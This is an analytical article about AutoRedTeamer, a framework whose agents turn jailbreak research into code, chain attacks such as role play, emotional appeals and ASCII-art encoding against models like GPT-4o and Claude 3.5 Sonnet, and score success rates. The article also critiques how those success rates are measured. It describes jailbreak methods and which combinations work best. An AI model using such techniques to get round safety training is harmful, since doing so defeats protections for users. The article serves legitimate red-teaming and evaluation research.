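# AutoRedTeamer: automated red teaming of language models with a growing attack library

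## What AutoRedTeamer is and how it works

AutoRedTeamer is a software framework that tests large language models for harmful behaviour with very little human involvement. It uses two agents, which are language models that carry out a series of steps and call other software. The strategy proposer agent searches the research literature for new ways to attack language models and turns them into code. The red-teaming agent runs that code against a chosen model and records what worked. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented the framework in *AutoRedTeamer*, along with experiments on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

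Red teaming means testing a model, called the target model, by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malware, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. A test case is one input meant to elicit one harmful behaviour, and it is called a seed prompt until an attack modifies it. An attack is a procedure that rewrites a test case to make the target more likely to comply, for example by recasting the request as role play or encoding the words that reveal it is harmful.

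Someone then has to decide whether the target's response is harmful. Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers usually give the job to a judge, a second language model that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The share of test cases that get a 1 is the attack success rate, or ASR. Zhou and colleagues write it as follows, where *N* is the number of test cases and *p′ᵢ* is the *i*-th test case after rewriting:

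$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(p'_i))$$

If the judge flags the responses to 120 test cases out of 240, the ASR is 0.5.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an ASR is only an estimate, and that what it estimates depends on the choice of harmful requests, the judge, and the rule for turning several attempts into one verdict. For example, an attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, so its ASR can be 0.10 if each attempt is scored separately or 0.65 if one success in ten attempts is enough. AutoRedTeamer makes repeated attempts at a test case and records a success when any of them works.

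The framework operates in a black-box setting. It has access to the target's inputs and outputs but not its weights or internal probabilities, so it cannot use attacks that require computing gradients inside the target. The goal is to maximize the ASR while keeping the test cases on topic. Among methods with similar ASRs, Zhou and colleagues prefer those that cover more kinds of attack and those that need fewer queries (calls to a language model).

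### The problem, and who set out to solve it

Zhou and colleagues argue that fixed, hand-assembled sets of test prompts become outdated because they can't incorporate new attacks, and that existing benchmarks omit some of the risk categories named in AI regulation. According to their paper, most of the automated red-teaming tools that already existed in 2025 refined one kind of attack in isolation, usually starting from a specific harmful request that a human had supplied. People still had to code each new attack and decide which ones to run.

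Choosing among attacks has become harder since. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes open-source toolkits with hundreds of prompt transformations and scoring methods, a catalogue that "has grown faster than any operator can fluently navigate it". AutoRedTeamer is built on the assumption that language models can take over the tedious work of coding attacks and choosing among them, and that combined attacks will succeed where single attacks fail.

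Andy Zhou of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is the first of ten authors, whose other affiliations are Stanford, the University of Chicago, Meta AI and the start-up Virtue AI. Zhou and colleagues posted the preprint on 20 March 2025 and have not revised the preprint since. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, with the same headline figures in its abstract as the preprint.

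Four authors (Yi Zeng, Yu Yang, Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li) listed an affiliation with Virtue AI, a company that sold products of the kind the paper evaluates. Koyejo and Li were also among its founders, and part of the work took place during an internship there. A month after the preprint, Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025) listed an "algorithmic red-teaming platform" first among the company's three products. The affiliations are now out of date. Meta hired Li and Koyejo in June 2026, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), and in August the security company Fortinet bought Virtue AI, which the law firm Cooley (2026) advised on the deal. By then the red-teaming product used more than 100 proprietary attack algorithms, according to Kovacs' *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*.

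### Phase one: from research paper to attack library

The framework keeps its attacks in an attack library, a set of coded procedures with a common interface. In the experiments, the library starts with four attacks that humans devised: a loop in which a language model keeps rephrasing the request, an encoding that turns words into pictures made of text characters, a collection of jailbreaks by various people, and one strong jailbreak by an expert. The strategy proposer agent's job is to add attacks to this library.

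The agent first searches Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers, for work on jailbreaking from the past year that differs from what the library already holds. The search returns metadata and abstracts. The agent gives each paper a composite score based on how novel its method is, how different it is from the existing attacks, and how well it reportedly performed on models like the target. Papers that score above a threshold go on to the next step. Reported performance is a convenient criterion, but it is slightly worrying because it favours papers with large claims. A later step does test each attack directly.

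Next the agent writes proposals. Some describe published attacks that a program can carry out in a black-box setting. Others combine the principles behind several papers into new attacks, so that the library isn't limited to what has already been published. Every proposal follows a set format that covers the weakness in the model, why the attack should exploit it, and how to implement and test the attack. The example in the appendix uses obscure cultural references, on the premise that a safety filter without the cultural background will not detect what a request is really asking for.

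A coding step then turns the proposal into a Python class that inherits from the framework's base attack class. Every attack therefore takes in a test case and returns a rewritten one, so the red-teaming agent can swap or chain attacks regardless of how each one works internally. Zhou and colleagues use Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the coding step and an open model, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, for everything else. The cultural-reference attack runs to about 600 lines of code and calls a language model several times to draft material, score the drafts and retry when a score is too low. Other attacks are little more than a single rewriting instruction.

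Finally, the agent tests the new attack on part of *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful behaviours for comparing red-teaming methods. It checks that the attack elicits harmful responses while the rewritten requests still make sense. If the attack's ASR is at least 30%, the agent adds it to the library with its first performance figures. Otherwise, the agent revises the code to fix errors or improve the design.

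How demanding the 30% threshold is depends on the size of the HarmBench subset, which Zhou and colleagues do not give. With 20 test cases and a requirement of more than 30%, an attack whose true success rate was only 25% would still pass about one time in five by luck, and each round of revision gives it another chance. The rule is therefore better at keeping out broken code than at ranking attacks. Whether an attack passes also depends on the target, because the pseudocode runs the test against the model under attack. Code that passes easily on a weakly defended model could fail on a better defended one. Zhou and colleagues also do not say whether the subset overlaps with the 240 HarmBench prompts on which they later score the whole framework. The attacks that came out of this process were of mixed quality.

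### Phase two: attacking the target

The red-teaming agent is a chain of five modules, each of them a language model with its own written instructions.

The Risk Analyzer takes the user's input, which can be as broad as "hate speech" or as narrow as one specific harmful request. It breaks a broad category like hate speech into components, such as coded language, and identifies where each might appear, for example in social media posts or academic writing. For a specific request, it varies the setting and the motive instead. The result is a test scope that lists risk components, each with concrete scenarios and the harmful outcome to look for.

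The Seed Prompt Generator writes test cases from this scope. Each has an identifier, a description, the expected outcome if the target fails, and the input itself. The generator later varies the wording and structure of test cases that are on topic but keep failing against the target. If a test case has drifted off topic or seems unlikely to work, the generator replaces it with a new one modelled on successful cases. Because the framework can start from just a category name, it can cover the AIR taxonomy, a list of 314 risk categories from regulations and company policies. For the HarmBench experiments, Zhou and colleagues switched the generator off and used the benchmark's own prompts, so that other methods would face the same requests.

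The Strategy Designer chooses the attack. It receives the current test case, a description of every attack in the library, the success rates of relevant combinations, and the attacks that have already failed on this case. It must name exactly one attack and justify the choice. The framework then applies the attack and sends the rewritten test case to the target.

The Evaluator, one of two modules that inspect the responses, is the judge inside the loop. It scores each response against the test scope from 1 (safe) to 10 (very harmful), on the theory that a judge told which harm to look for will miss less than one given a generic instruction. The score has to be converted to a yes or no, but the paper doesn't give a cut-off. The published comparisons use more standard judges. One set of experiments uses GPT-4o with HarmBench's grading prompt, and the other uses the evaluator from AIR-Bench,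 the benchmark that accompanies the AIR taxonomy.

The Relevance Checker looks for rewritten requests that have changed so much that the target answers something harmless, or harmful in a way the original request didn't ask about. It marks these cases for replacement and vague ones for refinement. Read literally, though, the pseudocode lets an off-topic case count as a success, because a rewritten case is added to the list of successes before the relevance check runs and no later step removes it.

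### What the memory stores

Attack memory has three components and records which attacks and combinations the framework has tried, how often they worked and what resources they used.

- **Long-term memory** holds earlier test cases and the attacks chosen for them. To search it, the framework converts each test case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new test case it looks up the nearest old ones and the attacks that worked on them.
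- **Attack metrics** are running statistics for each attack: its success rate, its cost in queries and the number of times the agent has used it.
- **Short-term memory** is the trajectory of the current test case, meaning the sequence of attacks applied to it so far.

The framework also computes success rates for combinations of attacks. All of this information goes into the prompt of the Strategy Designer, a language model that chooses attacks without a fixed formula for weighing the numbers. In the ablation tests, its choices were considerably worse when it didn't have the numbers.

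Any system that learns this way has to divide its effort between attacks that have done well and attacks it knows little about. Statisticians have exact rules for this trade-off, but AutoRedTeamer relies on a paragraph of instructions to the Strategy Designer. It is told to prioritise attacks with few or no attempts so far, with ten attempts as the cutoff, over the attack with the highest current success rate. It is also told to favour attacks that need no queries, such as fixed templates, if they have not yet been tried on the current test case.

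Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. An attack that truly works half the time will succeed anywhere from two to eight times in ten attempts, in about 98% of cases. A run over 240 prompts has room for ten attempts at each of a dozen attacks, which takes 120. It doesn't have room to test every pair this way, because a dozen attacks make 132 ordered pairs, and ten attempts at each would take 1,320. For most combinations, the Strategy Designer must therefore rely on very few observations or on its general judgment of which attacks work well together.

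### One test case, two attacks

The paper's appendix contains a misinformation test case that got a harmful response from GPT-4o after two rewrites, one adding role play and the other an emotional appeal. The walk-through below uses the same two kinds of attack to show how AutoRedTeamer's parts work together, but all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a user enters "misinformation", and the Seed Prompt Generator produces a request for a blog post that misrepresents an official report. Suppose also that the library holds just three attacks, with this record:

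| Attack | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Queries per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play rewrite | 30 | 12 | 40% | 1 |
| Emotional appeal | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 |
| Repeated rephrasing by a language model | 20 | 11 | 55% | 20 |

In the first round, long-term memory returns five similar test cases, three of which succeeded with role play. The Strategy Designer chooses the role-play rewrite. The target refuses, the Evaluator gives the response a 2, and the Relevance Checker finds the test case still on topic. Role play's record is now 12 successes in 31 attempts, or 39%.

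In the second round, short-term memory shows that role play has already failed here. Repeated rephrasing has the best success rate, but it takes a lot of compute and the agent has tried it often. The emotional appeal has the worst rate, but it has been tried only six times, so the ten-attempt rule favours it. The combination record also supports it, since role play followed by an emotional appeal has worked in two of three tries. The Strategy Designer picks the emotional appeal, and the framework applies it to the text that already contains the role play. This time the target complies and the Evaluator gives a 9.

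The combination has now succeeded in three of four attempts. It is less clear whether the emotional appeal's own success rate should also rise, since the role play may have been partly responsible, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they divide credit between combined attacks. Each round took five queries if each step (choosing, rewriting, responding, scoring and checking relevance) needs one. The two rounds therefore took ten, in line with the 9 to 16 per test case that the paper reports.

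### Where the text and the pseudocode differ

The paper describes the method in prose and module instructions, and again as pseudocode in an appendix. The two versions are inconsistent in several places.

| Step | Text and module instructions | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | Semantic Scholar | arXiv |
| New attack below 30% ASR | The agent revises it | The attack is left out |
| Memory at the start | Can carry over from earlier sessions | Empty |
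| Test case in the next round | Keeps the earlier rewrites | Returns to its original wording |

The source of papers hardly matters, because Semantic Scholar indexes arXiv preprints and most jailbreak research appears on arXiv. The missing revision step matters somewhat more, because it determines whether a promising attack with a bug in its code can be fixed and tried again.

The last row concerns whether attacks build on one another, which is central to the design. In the pseudocode of Zhou and colleagues, each round applies an attack to the original test case and stores the result under a new name, and the next round starts from the original again. The second round of the example would then have sent the target an emotional appeal with no role play in it. Attacks could be combined only if the Strategy Designer chose several at once, but it is instructed to choose a single attack and apply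 it "on top of the previous attacks". The appendix also counts how often each attack follows another on the same test case, which makes most sense if the rewrites accumulate. The pseudocode is probably a simplification, but anyone who rebuilt AutoRedTeamer exactly from it would get a system that keeps trying single attacks and never combines them.

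## Head-to-head tests against other red-teaming methods

Zhou and colleagues ran AutoRedTeamer and seven other methods on the same 240 of HarmBench's 400 text requests, against four models of the 2024 generation: Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o judged the responses, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from papers that use HarmBench's own judge, a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B model.

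### The rival methods

Four of the rival methods adapt to the target. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In PAIR, one language model writes a jailbreak, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The first model then reads all of this and tries again. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations side by side, each up to three rounds long, for up to 90 attempts per request. TAP turns the same search into a tree, in which the attacking model tries several variants at each step and drops the weak branches. Rainbow Teaming evolves a pool of prompts, guided by eight styles of attack.

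AutoDAN-Turbo, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), is the method most similar to AutoRedTeamer. It also builds a library, but from its own trial and error. Whenever one attempt gets a more harmful response than another, a language model summarises what changed and saves it as a strategy, indexed by the target's response before the improvement. If a target later refuses in similar words, the attacker retrieves that strategy. Bo Li co-wrote both papers, which makes it a little less likely that Zhou and colleagues set up AutoDAN-Turbo carelessly for the comparison.

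The other three methods are fixed templates: the expert's jailbreak, the encoding that turns words into ASCII art, and a few-shot attack, which puts examples before the request. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the number of queries per test case in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Set-up queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
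| AutoRedTeamer | 0.82 (14) | 0.69 (16) | 0.96 (9) | 0.28 (12) | 82 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.67 (8) | 0.76 (6) | 0.96 (3) | 0.02 (258) | 60,000 |
| TAP | 0.60 (762) | 0.66 (683) | 0.88 (632) | 0.05 (723) | none |
| PAIR | 0.60 (26) | 0.53 (27) | 0.81 (25) | 0.04 (25) | none |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.18 (4) | 0.16 (4) | 0.71 (4) | 0.00 (4) | 6,000 |
| Expert's jailbreak | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.14 | – |
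| Text-picture encoding | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.01 | – |
| Few-shot examples | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.00 | – |

### Which of the leads hold up

AutoRedTeamer has the highest ASR on Llama and Claude, but AutoDAN-Turbo does better on GPT-4o and ties with it on Mixtral. The original table's caption, "higher ASR at a lower cost for all models", is therefore wrong. Zhou and colleagues also exaggerate when they write that no other method gets a nontrivial ASR on Claude. The expert's jailbreak, a fixed piece of text, succeeds there on about 34 of the 240 requests. AutoRedTeamer succeeds on about 67, roughly double the next-best method's total, which is a good result on the hardest target.

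The abstract's claim of a "20% higher" success rate on Llama is ambiguous because it doesn't name the method being compared. AutoRedTeamer's success rate is 0.82, which is 22 percentage points above PAIR and TAP. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest rival on that model, reaches 0.67, so AutoRedTeamer leads it by 15 points, or 22% in relative terms. A reader who takes the claim to mean 20 points over the best existing method will overestimate the lead.

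With 240 requests, some of these gaps could be luck. The standard error of an ASR of *p* on *N* requests is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

which is 2.5 points at 0.82 and 3.0 points at 0.67. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the 15-point lead over AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama is nearly four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The 7-point deficit on GPT-4o is only 1.7 standard errors. A gap that large would turn up about one time in twelve between two equally good methods. AutoRedTeamer's 3-point lead over TAP on GPT-4o means almost nothing. Since every method faced the same requests, a request-by-request comparison would give sharper answers, but Zhou and colleagues report only totals.

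This calculation ignores variation between runs. AutoRedTeamer learns as it goes, so a few lucky early successes could make a second run develop differently. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that an ASR describes one session and may not reproduce, and suggests pooling several runs. Zhou and colleagues give one figure per cell. They report the text-picture encoding on Llama-3.1-70B three times, at 0.32 in the main comparison, 0.39 in a test of defences and 0.40 in a list of individual attacks, but don't explain the differences.

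A rival method's results also depend on who sets it up. In the preprint of *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), Rainbow Teaming came second, with an average ASR of 33.1% over eight models, ahead of TAP at 26.0% and PAIR at 22.8%. In the table above, Rainbow Teaming is the worst of the adaptive methods on every target. PAIR does better in the table, with 60% on Llama-3.1-70B compared with 21.5% on Llama-3-70B in the preprint. The targets, judges and attacking models all differ, so both sets of figures could be right, but it would be unwise to treat either ranking as settled.

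The comparison also calls for caution because four of the seven rivals (PAIR and the three templates) are attacks in AutoRedTeamer's own library. A system that can use all four ought to beat each of them alone. A fairer test would be whether it beats running all four in turn and counting a success if any one works. AutoRedTeamer passes this test on Claude, where it scores 0.28. The four attacks together could score at most 0.19, the sum of their individual scores, and only if no two ever succeeded on the same request. It is impossible to tell whether AutoRedTeamer passes on Llama, because Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the attacks succeed on the same requests. If the four succeeded independently, running them all would score 0.94, well above AutoRedTeamer's 0.82, but their successes probably overlap a lot, which would lower that figure.

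### What the tests cost

According to the abstract, AutoRedTeamer reduces computation by 46%. That figure matches the query counts on Llama, 14 against PAIR's 26, but not the running times. AutoRedTeamer took 4 hours 25 minutes on the Llama test, nearly three times as long as PAIR, which took 1 hour 36 minutes. TAP took 6 hours 14 minutes. AutoRedTeamer may be slower than PAIR partly because PAIR's conversations can run in parallel, whereas AutoRedTeamer has to see the result of one attack before it chooses the next.

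Counting set-up queries changes how AutoRedTeamer compares with methods that build something in advance. For 240 requests on Llama, AutoRedTeamer uses about 3,400 queries (14 per request plus 82 for set-up), compared with about 6,200 for PAIR, 7,000 for Rainbow Teaming, 62,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 183,000 for TAP. AutoDAN-Turbo uses nearly all of its queries to build its library. After that, it uses six fewer queries per request than AutoRedTeamer on Llama, so it would take about 10,000 requests to make up for its larger set-up.

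That makes AutoRedTeamer the better choice for a single evaluation. It may not be for a company that tests models all year, because AutoDAN-Turbo's library can be reused. Liu and colleagues built a library against a small Llama 2 model and found that it also worked on other targets without any updating. If a finished library carries over, the break-even point of 10,000 requests equals about 42 runs of this size. On GPT-4o, where AutoDAN-Turbo saves ten queries per request, the break-even point is about 6,000 requests, or 25 runs.

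The set-up figure of 82 queries looks low. AutoRedTeamer added eight attacks to its library, which works out to about ten queries per attack for reading papers, writing code and running the validation test. If each validation case takes one call to the target and one to the judge, ten queries cover five cases at most. Either the validation subset was very small or the count leaves something out. Even with ten times as many set-up queries, though, AutoRedTeamer would still use far fewer queries than PAIR.

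The query counts per test case are a more serious problem. PAIR stops at its first success and otherwise uses up its budget, so it should need many more queries on a target that it rarely breaks. Yet its count is 25 on both Mixtral, where it succeeds 81% of the time, and Claude, where it succeeds 4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues must have either given it a much smaller budget than the original 90 attempts or counted only the successes. The preprint of *AutoDAN-Turbo* counts only successes and notes that including failures would raise the numbers for PAIR and TAP. If the counts here also exclude failures, the totals above are too low for every method that fails often. If PAIR had a smaller budget instead, a larger one might have raised its ASR.

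The cost of a query also differs between methods, because PAIR and TAP used GPT-4o as the attacking model, while most of AutoRedTeamer runs on the open model Mixtral-8x22B.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second is measurement validity, which means that the prompts and the judge must measure those quantities properly. They argue that many published comparisons already fail the first condition.

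Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one. The new method sampled 392 responses per request, under 49 different settings of the target, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful. The established method got a single response. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the chance that any one response was harmful stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose. In another test, they sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses very random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of the same model, the best jailbreak had scored 88% and many others less than 60%. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, but the result still suggests that repeating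 a plain request can work better than many sophisticated attacks.

They conclude that a paper that counts the best of several attempts should show that its method beats plain repetition. Zhou and colleagues do not include that baseline. AutoRedTeamer tries one attack after another on the same request, while the templates, as far as the paper describes them, get one attempt. At roughly five queries per round, its 9 to 16 queries allow two or three attempts. Two or three attempts are a mild advantage compared with 392, but they can matter.

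With three attempts per request, the expert's jailbreak on Claude, which has an ASR of 0.14, would score between 0.14 and 0.36. It would stay at 0.14 if some requests always succeeded and the rest never did, and rise to 1 − 0.86³, or 0.36, if every request had the same 14% chance on each attempt. AutoRedTeamer's 0.28 is inside that range. The same calculation for Llama gives a range from 0.63 to 0.95, which includes AutoRedTeamer's 0.82. So its lead over the templates could come from better choices of attack, more attempts, or both. The comparison with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo is sounder in this respect because they also make repeated attempts, although in different numbers.

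The judge is a further source of error. For a single attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Suppose two targets both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. They can still get ASRs of 0.60 and 0.46, if the judge's mistakes on one are mostly false alarms and on the other mostly misses.

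These error rates vary a lot even between similar judges. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. GPT-4 flagged 16% of the harmless responses and missed 7% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 7% and missed 51%. Zhou and colleagues report no error rates for GPT-4o. GPT-4o evidently recognises plain refusals, since two methods scored 0.00 on Claude. It is more likely to misjudge garbled or off-topic responses, which heavy rewriting could well produce more often than a simple template does. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to flag a harmless response.

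Comparisons that don't fix the compute budget are still common. For example, *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts an attack on a HarmBench request as successful if any of 150 attempts works, and compares the result with figures taken from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes a better approach and compares automated methods at the same amount of compute.

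### Tests against defences

Zhou and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.1-70B with three defences in place. Prompt optimization adds text tuned to keep the model safe, refusal demonstrations show the model examples of refusing harmful requests, and input smoothing perturbs the input so that a finely tuned attack fails.

| Attack | No defence | Prompt optimization | Refusal demonstrations | Input smoothing |
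|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| PAIR | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Few-shot examples | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Text-picture encoding | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

AutoRedTeamer has the highest ASR in every column. The paper also claims that it degrades the least, which is true only in relative terms. Refusal demonstrations lowered AutoRedTeamer's ASR by 28 points and PAIR's by 24, or 34% and 40% of their starting values. The most striking result is that the prompt optimization defence nearly eliminated PAIR's successes but only halved AutoRedTeamer's. Andy Zhou and Bo Li helped to develop that defence, so they had no obvious reason to test a weak version of it.

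A likely explanation is that a defence designed around one kind of attack leaves others open, and AutoRedTeamer can switch to those. This can't be confirmed from the table, which omits the expert's jailbreak, AutoDAN-Turbo and TAP. The expert's jailbreak is the most important omission because it is the strongest template on Llama. If prompt optimization leaves it largely intact, much of AutoRedTeamer's 0.39 may come from that single attack.

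### Starting from risk categories

In the second main experiment, AutoRedTeamer received only the names of the 314 categories in the AIR taxonomy and wrote its own test cases. Zhou and colleagues excluded encodings and other attacks that obscure the meaning, so the prompts would be readable and reusable. They compared these prompts with AIR-Bench's human-curated prompts for the same categories, scoring both sets with the AIR-Bench evaluator. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR was 0.21 for the AIR-Bench prompts and 0.90 for AutoRedTeamer's. AutoRedTeamer also had a higher ASR on the other targets, and its ASR rose with further rounds of refinement.

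This is the largest gap in the paper and the hardest to interpret. AutoRedTeamer revised its prompts for up to 20 rounds against the same model it was then scored on, while the AIR-Bench prompts stayed unchanged. AutoRedTeamer also replaces test cases that keep failing, so the final set may lean towards requests that the target was always more willing to fulfil. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about comparing ASRs across sets of prompts that haven't been matched for difficulty, as this experiment does. The result shows that AutoRedTeamer can find many failures that a fixed benchmark misses, but not that its prompts are more than four times as good.

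Two further tests would have distinguished between the explanations. Refining the AIR-Bench prompts in the same way would have shown how much the starting prompts matter. Running AutoRedTeamer's finished prompts on a model they were not refined against would have shown whether they are useful as a general benchmark. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may overfit to one model's weaknesses.

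Zhou and colleagues also claim in the abstract that AutoRedTeamer matches the diversity of human-curated benchmarks. Their evidence is a plot of embeddings for successful test cases from three of the 43 broader AIR categories. AutoRedTeamer's points spread about as widely as AIR-Bench's and lie closer to them than PAIR's do. PAIR started from the same seed prompts, so its narrower spread must come from the rewriting rather than the choice of topics. But Zhou and colleagues give no numerical measure of diversity, and a plot of successes cannot show which kinds of request AutoRedTeamer tried and failed to get past the target.

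## Ablation tests of attack memory and attack selection

Zhou and colleagues ran two ablation tests on GPT-4o, each removing one part of AutoRedTeamer, to see which parts account for its head-to-head scores. In the first, the Strategy Designer still chose the attacks but no longer saw the successful or relevant combinations in attack memory. In the second, the framework picked attacks at random.

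| Version | ASR | Queries per test case | Tokens per test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.69 | 16 | 19,000 |
| No memory | 0.43 | 24 | 26,000 |
| Random selection | 0.12 | 20 | 23,000 |

The 26-point gap between the first two rows shows the effect of adding memory when a language model already chooses the attacks. Memory also reduces the computation needed, presumably because the framework finds a working attack sooner and stops. The 31-point gap between the last two rows shows the effect of having the language model choose attacks without memory rather than selecting them at random. Zhou and colleagues attribute 57 points to the model's judgment, but that figure compares random selection with the full system, so it includes the effect of memory.

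With 240 prompts, the 26-point gap is about six standard errors, far too large to come from chance variation in which requests succeeded. But each row again appears to be a single run, and the result may not hold for other targets. Memory can add little on Mixtral-8x7B, where the expert's jailbreak alone succeeds 91% of the time, and it fills slowly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where successes are rare.

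### How strong the baselines are

Random selection scored only 0.12 with 20 queries per test case, which is surprisingly low because 20 queries are enough for about four rounds. Based on the head-to-head scores on GPT-4o, one random pick from the library of twelve attacks should succeed about 11% of the time, even if only PAIR and the three templates ever work. Four independent picks could reach about 37%.

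This is probably because rewrites accumulate. If a role play is rewritten in a dialect and then encoded, the target may be unable to follow the request, or the judge may no longer classify the answer as harmful. If so, part of the language model's 31-point advantage comes from avoiding nonsensical combinations, which a few simple rules might also do.

The no-memory version scored 0.43 on GPT-4o, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.39 of the text-picture encoding used alone and below PAIR's 0.53. The Strategy Designer therefore did no better than one well-chosen attack when it had no record of what had worked. A rule that always tries the attack with the highest success rate so far would have been a useful extra baseline, because it would show whether the language model is needed once success rates are available.

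It is also unclear how much of the memory Zhou and colleagues removed. If the ablated version also lost the list of attacks that had already failed on the current test case, it may have wasted rounds repeating them. That would make the long-term record look more valuable than it is.

### How the choices changed during a run

Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of learning in a run against Llama-3.1-70B by comparing the attacks the agent chose for the first and last tenths of the prompts. At first the memory was empty and the agent explored. By the end it chose the collection of human-written jailbreaks and the few-shot attack more often, and it still used the expert's jailbreak.

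This fits their account, but part of the shift would happen anyway, because the ten-attempt rule favours exploration early on and matters less as the run continues. Each tenth of the run is also only 24 prompts, and these may be of different types if the framework took them in benchmark order. A better test of learning would be whether the ASR rises during the run, as it should if memory helps.

The transition matrix from a Llama run shows how often each attack followed another on the same test case. The agent often started with few-shot examples. It rarely chose PAIR or the historical-setting rewrite second, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to high cost or low individual success rates. It also rarely used the same attack twice in a row. The agent returned to a limited number of sequences instead of searching every pair, and most of those sequences included rewrites that do poorly alone.

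However, the matrix counts choices rather than successes. A language model can favor certain choices without having learned them from results, so a matrix from the no-memory version would have been a useful comparison. The original matrix also leaves out attacks that work immediately, because a second attack follows only when the first fails.

### A fixed pair that matches the adaptive system

Zhou and colleagues then tested the ten best-performing combinations from the agent's memory separately on HarmBench, again with Llama-3.1-70B as the target, because a success rate based on a handful of prompts may not hold for the whole set. The best pair, the expert's jailbreak with the text-picture encoding, scored 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the full adaptive system.

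The result is good evidence that combining attacks works. Alone, one attack scored 0.63 and the other between 0.32 and 0.40. If they succeeded independently, trying each attack once on every request would work on 75% to 78% of requests, or fewer if both tended to succeed on the same requests. The combined prompt did better than that in a single attempt.

It is also evidence that the framework works as a search tool. Even a rough screen of every ordered pair on 20 requests would take about 5,300 queries with a judge, more than AutoRedTeamer used in its whole run.

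But once a tester knows the pair, choosing attacks adaptively may add little on this target. The tester could send every request through the same two rewrites and get the same ASR with a fraction of the 14 queries that AutoRedTeamer uses per test case. To test whether adaptation still helps, Zhou and colleagues could have started with the pair and let the agent continue on the 17% of requests where the pair failed. They also don't report the pair's ASR on GPT-4o or Claude, where a different combination might be best.

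The 0.83 is probably a little too high, because the pair was the best of ten and was scored on the same benchmark that the agent used to find it. If all ten combinations had a true success rate of 0.78, the highest score from ten independent tests would still average about 0.82. The inflation should be smaller here because the ten tests shared the same requests. Testing the pair on new requests would have shown whether its score was inflated.

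### Memory in an agent that attacks code agents

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested memory on a different task, attacking code agents, which write and run programs. The test cases covered 27 risky scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive file, with 30 versions of each. Scripts checked whether the harm had occurred in a sandbox, so the test doesn't rely on a language model to judge the outcome. It isn't fully independent of AutoRedTeamer, though, because Yu Yang, Zhaorun Chen and Bo Li worked on both systems.

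RedCodeAgent stores the full history of each successful attack and retrieves the three most useful entries for a new case. It ranks them by

$$S = S_r + S_t - \rho L$$

where *S_r* and *S_t* measure how similar the scenario and the detailed description are to those of the new case, *L* is the length of the stored attack, and *ρ* is a small penalty (0.02) that favours short attacks.

With the 810 cases in shuffled order, removing RedCodeAgent's memory lowered its attack success rate from 70.25% to 61.23% on one code agent and from 77.78% to 68.02% on another. Both drops are about four standard errors. Unmodified requests succeeded about 56% of the time on each agent, so memory accounts for roughly half of RedCodeAgent's improvement over them.

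Memory helped in both systems, but by 9 or 10 points here compared with 26 in AutoRedTeamer. The smaller effect is a little surprising, because 30 versions of one scenario resemble each other far more than HarmBench's requests do, which should make retrieval easier. Memory may have had less to add here because plain requests already worked so often.

Guo and colleagues also started one run with 36 successful attacks already in memory. It scored 70.86%, compared with 72.47% for a run that started with an empty memory. AutoRedTeamer can carry memory over from earlier sessions too, but this result suggests that doing so may not help much in long runs. It could still help in short runs, where the agent has less time to build its own record.

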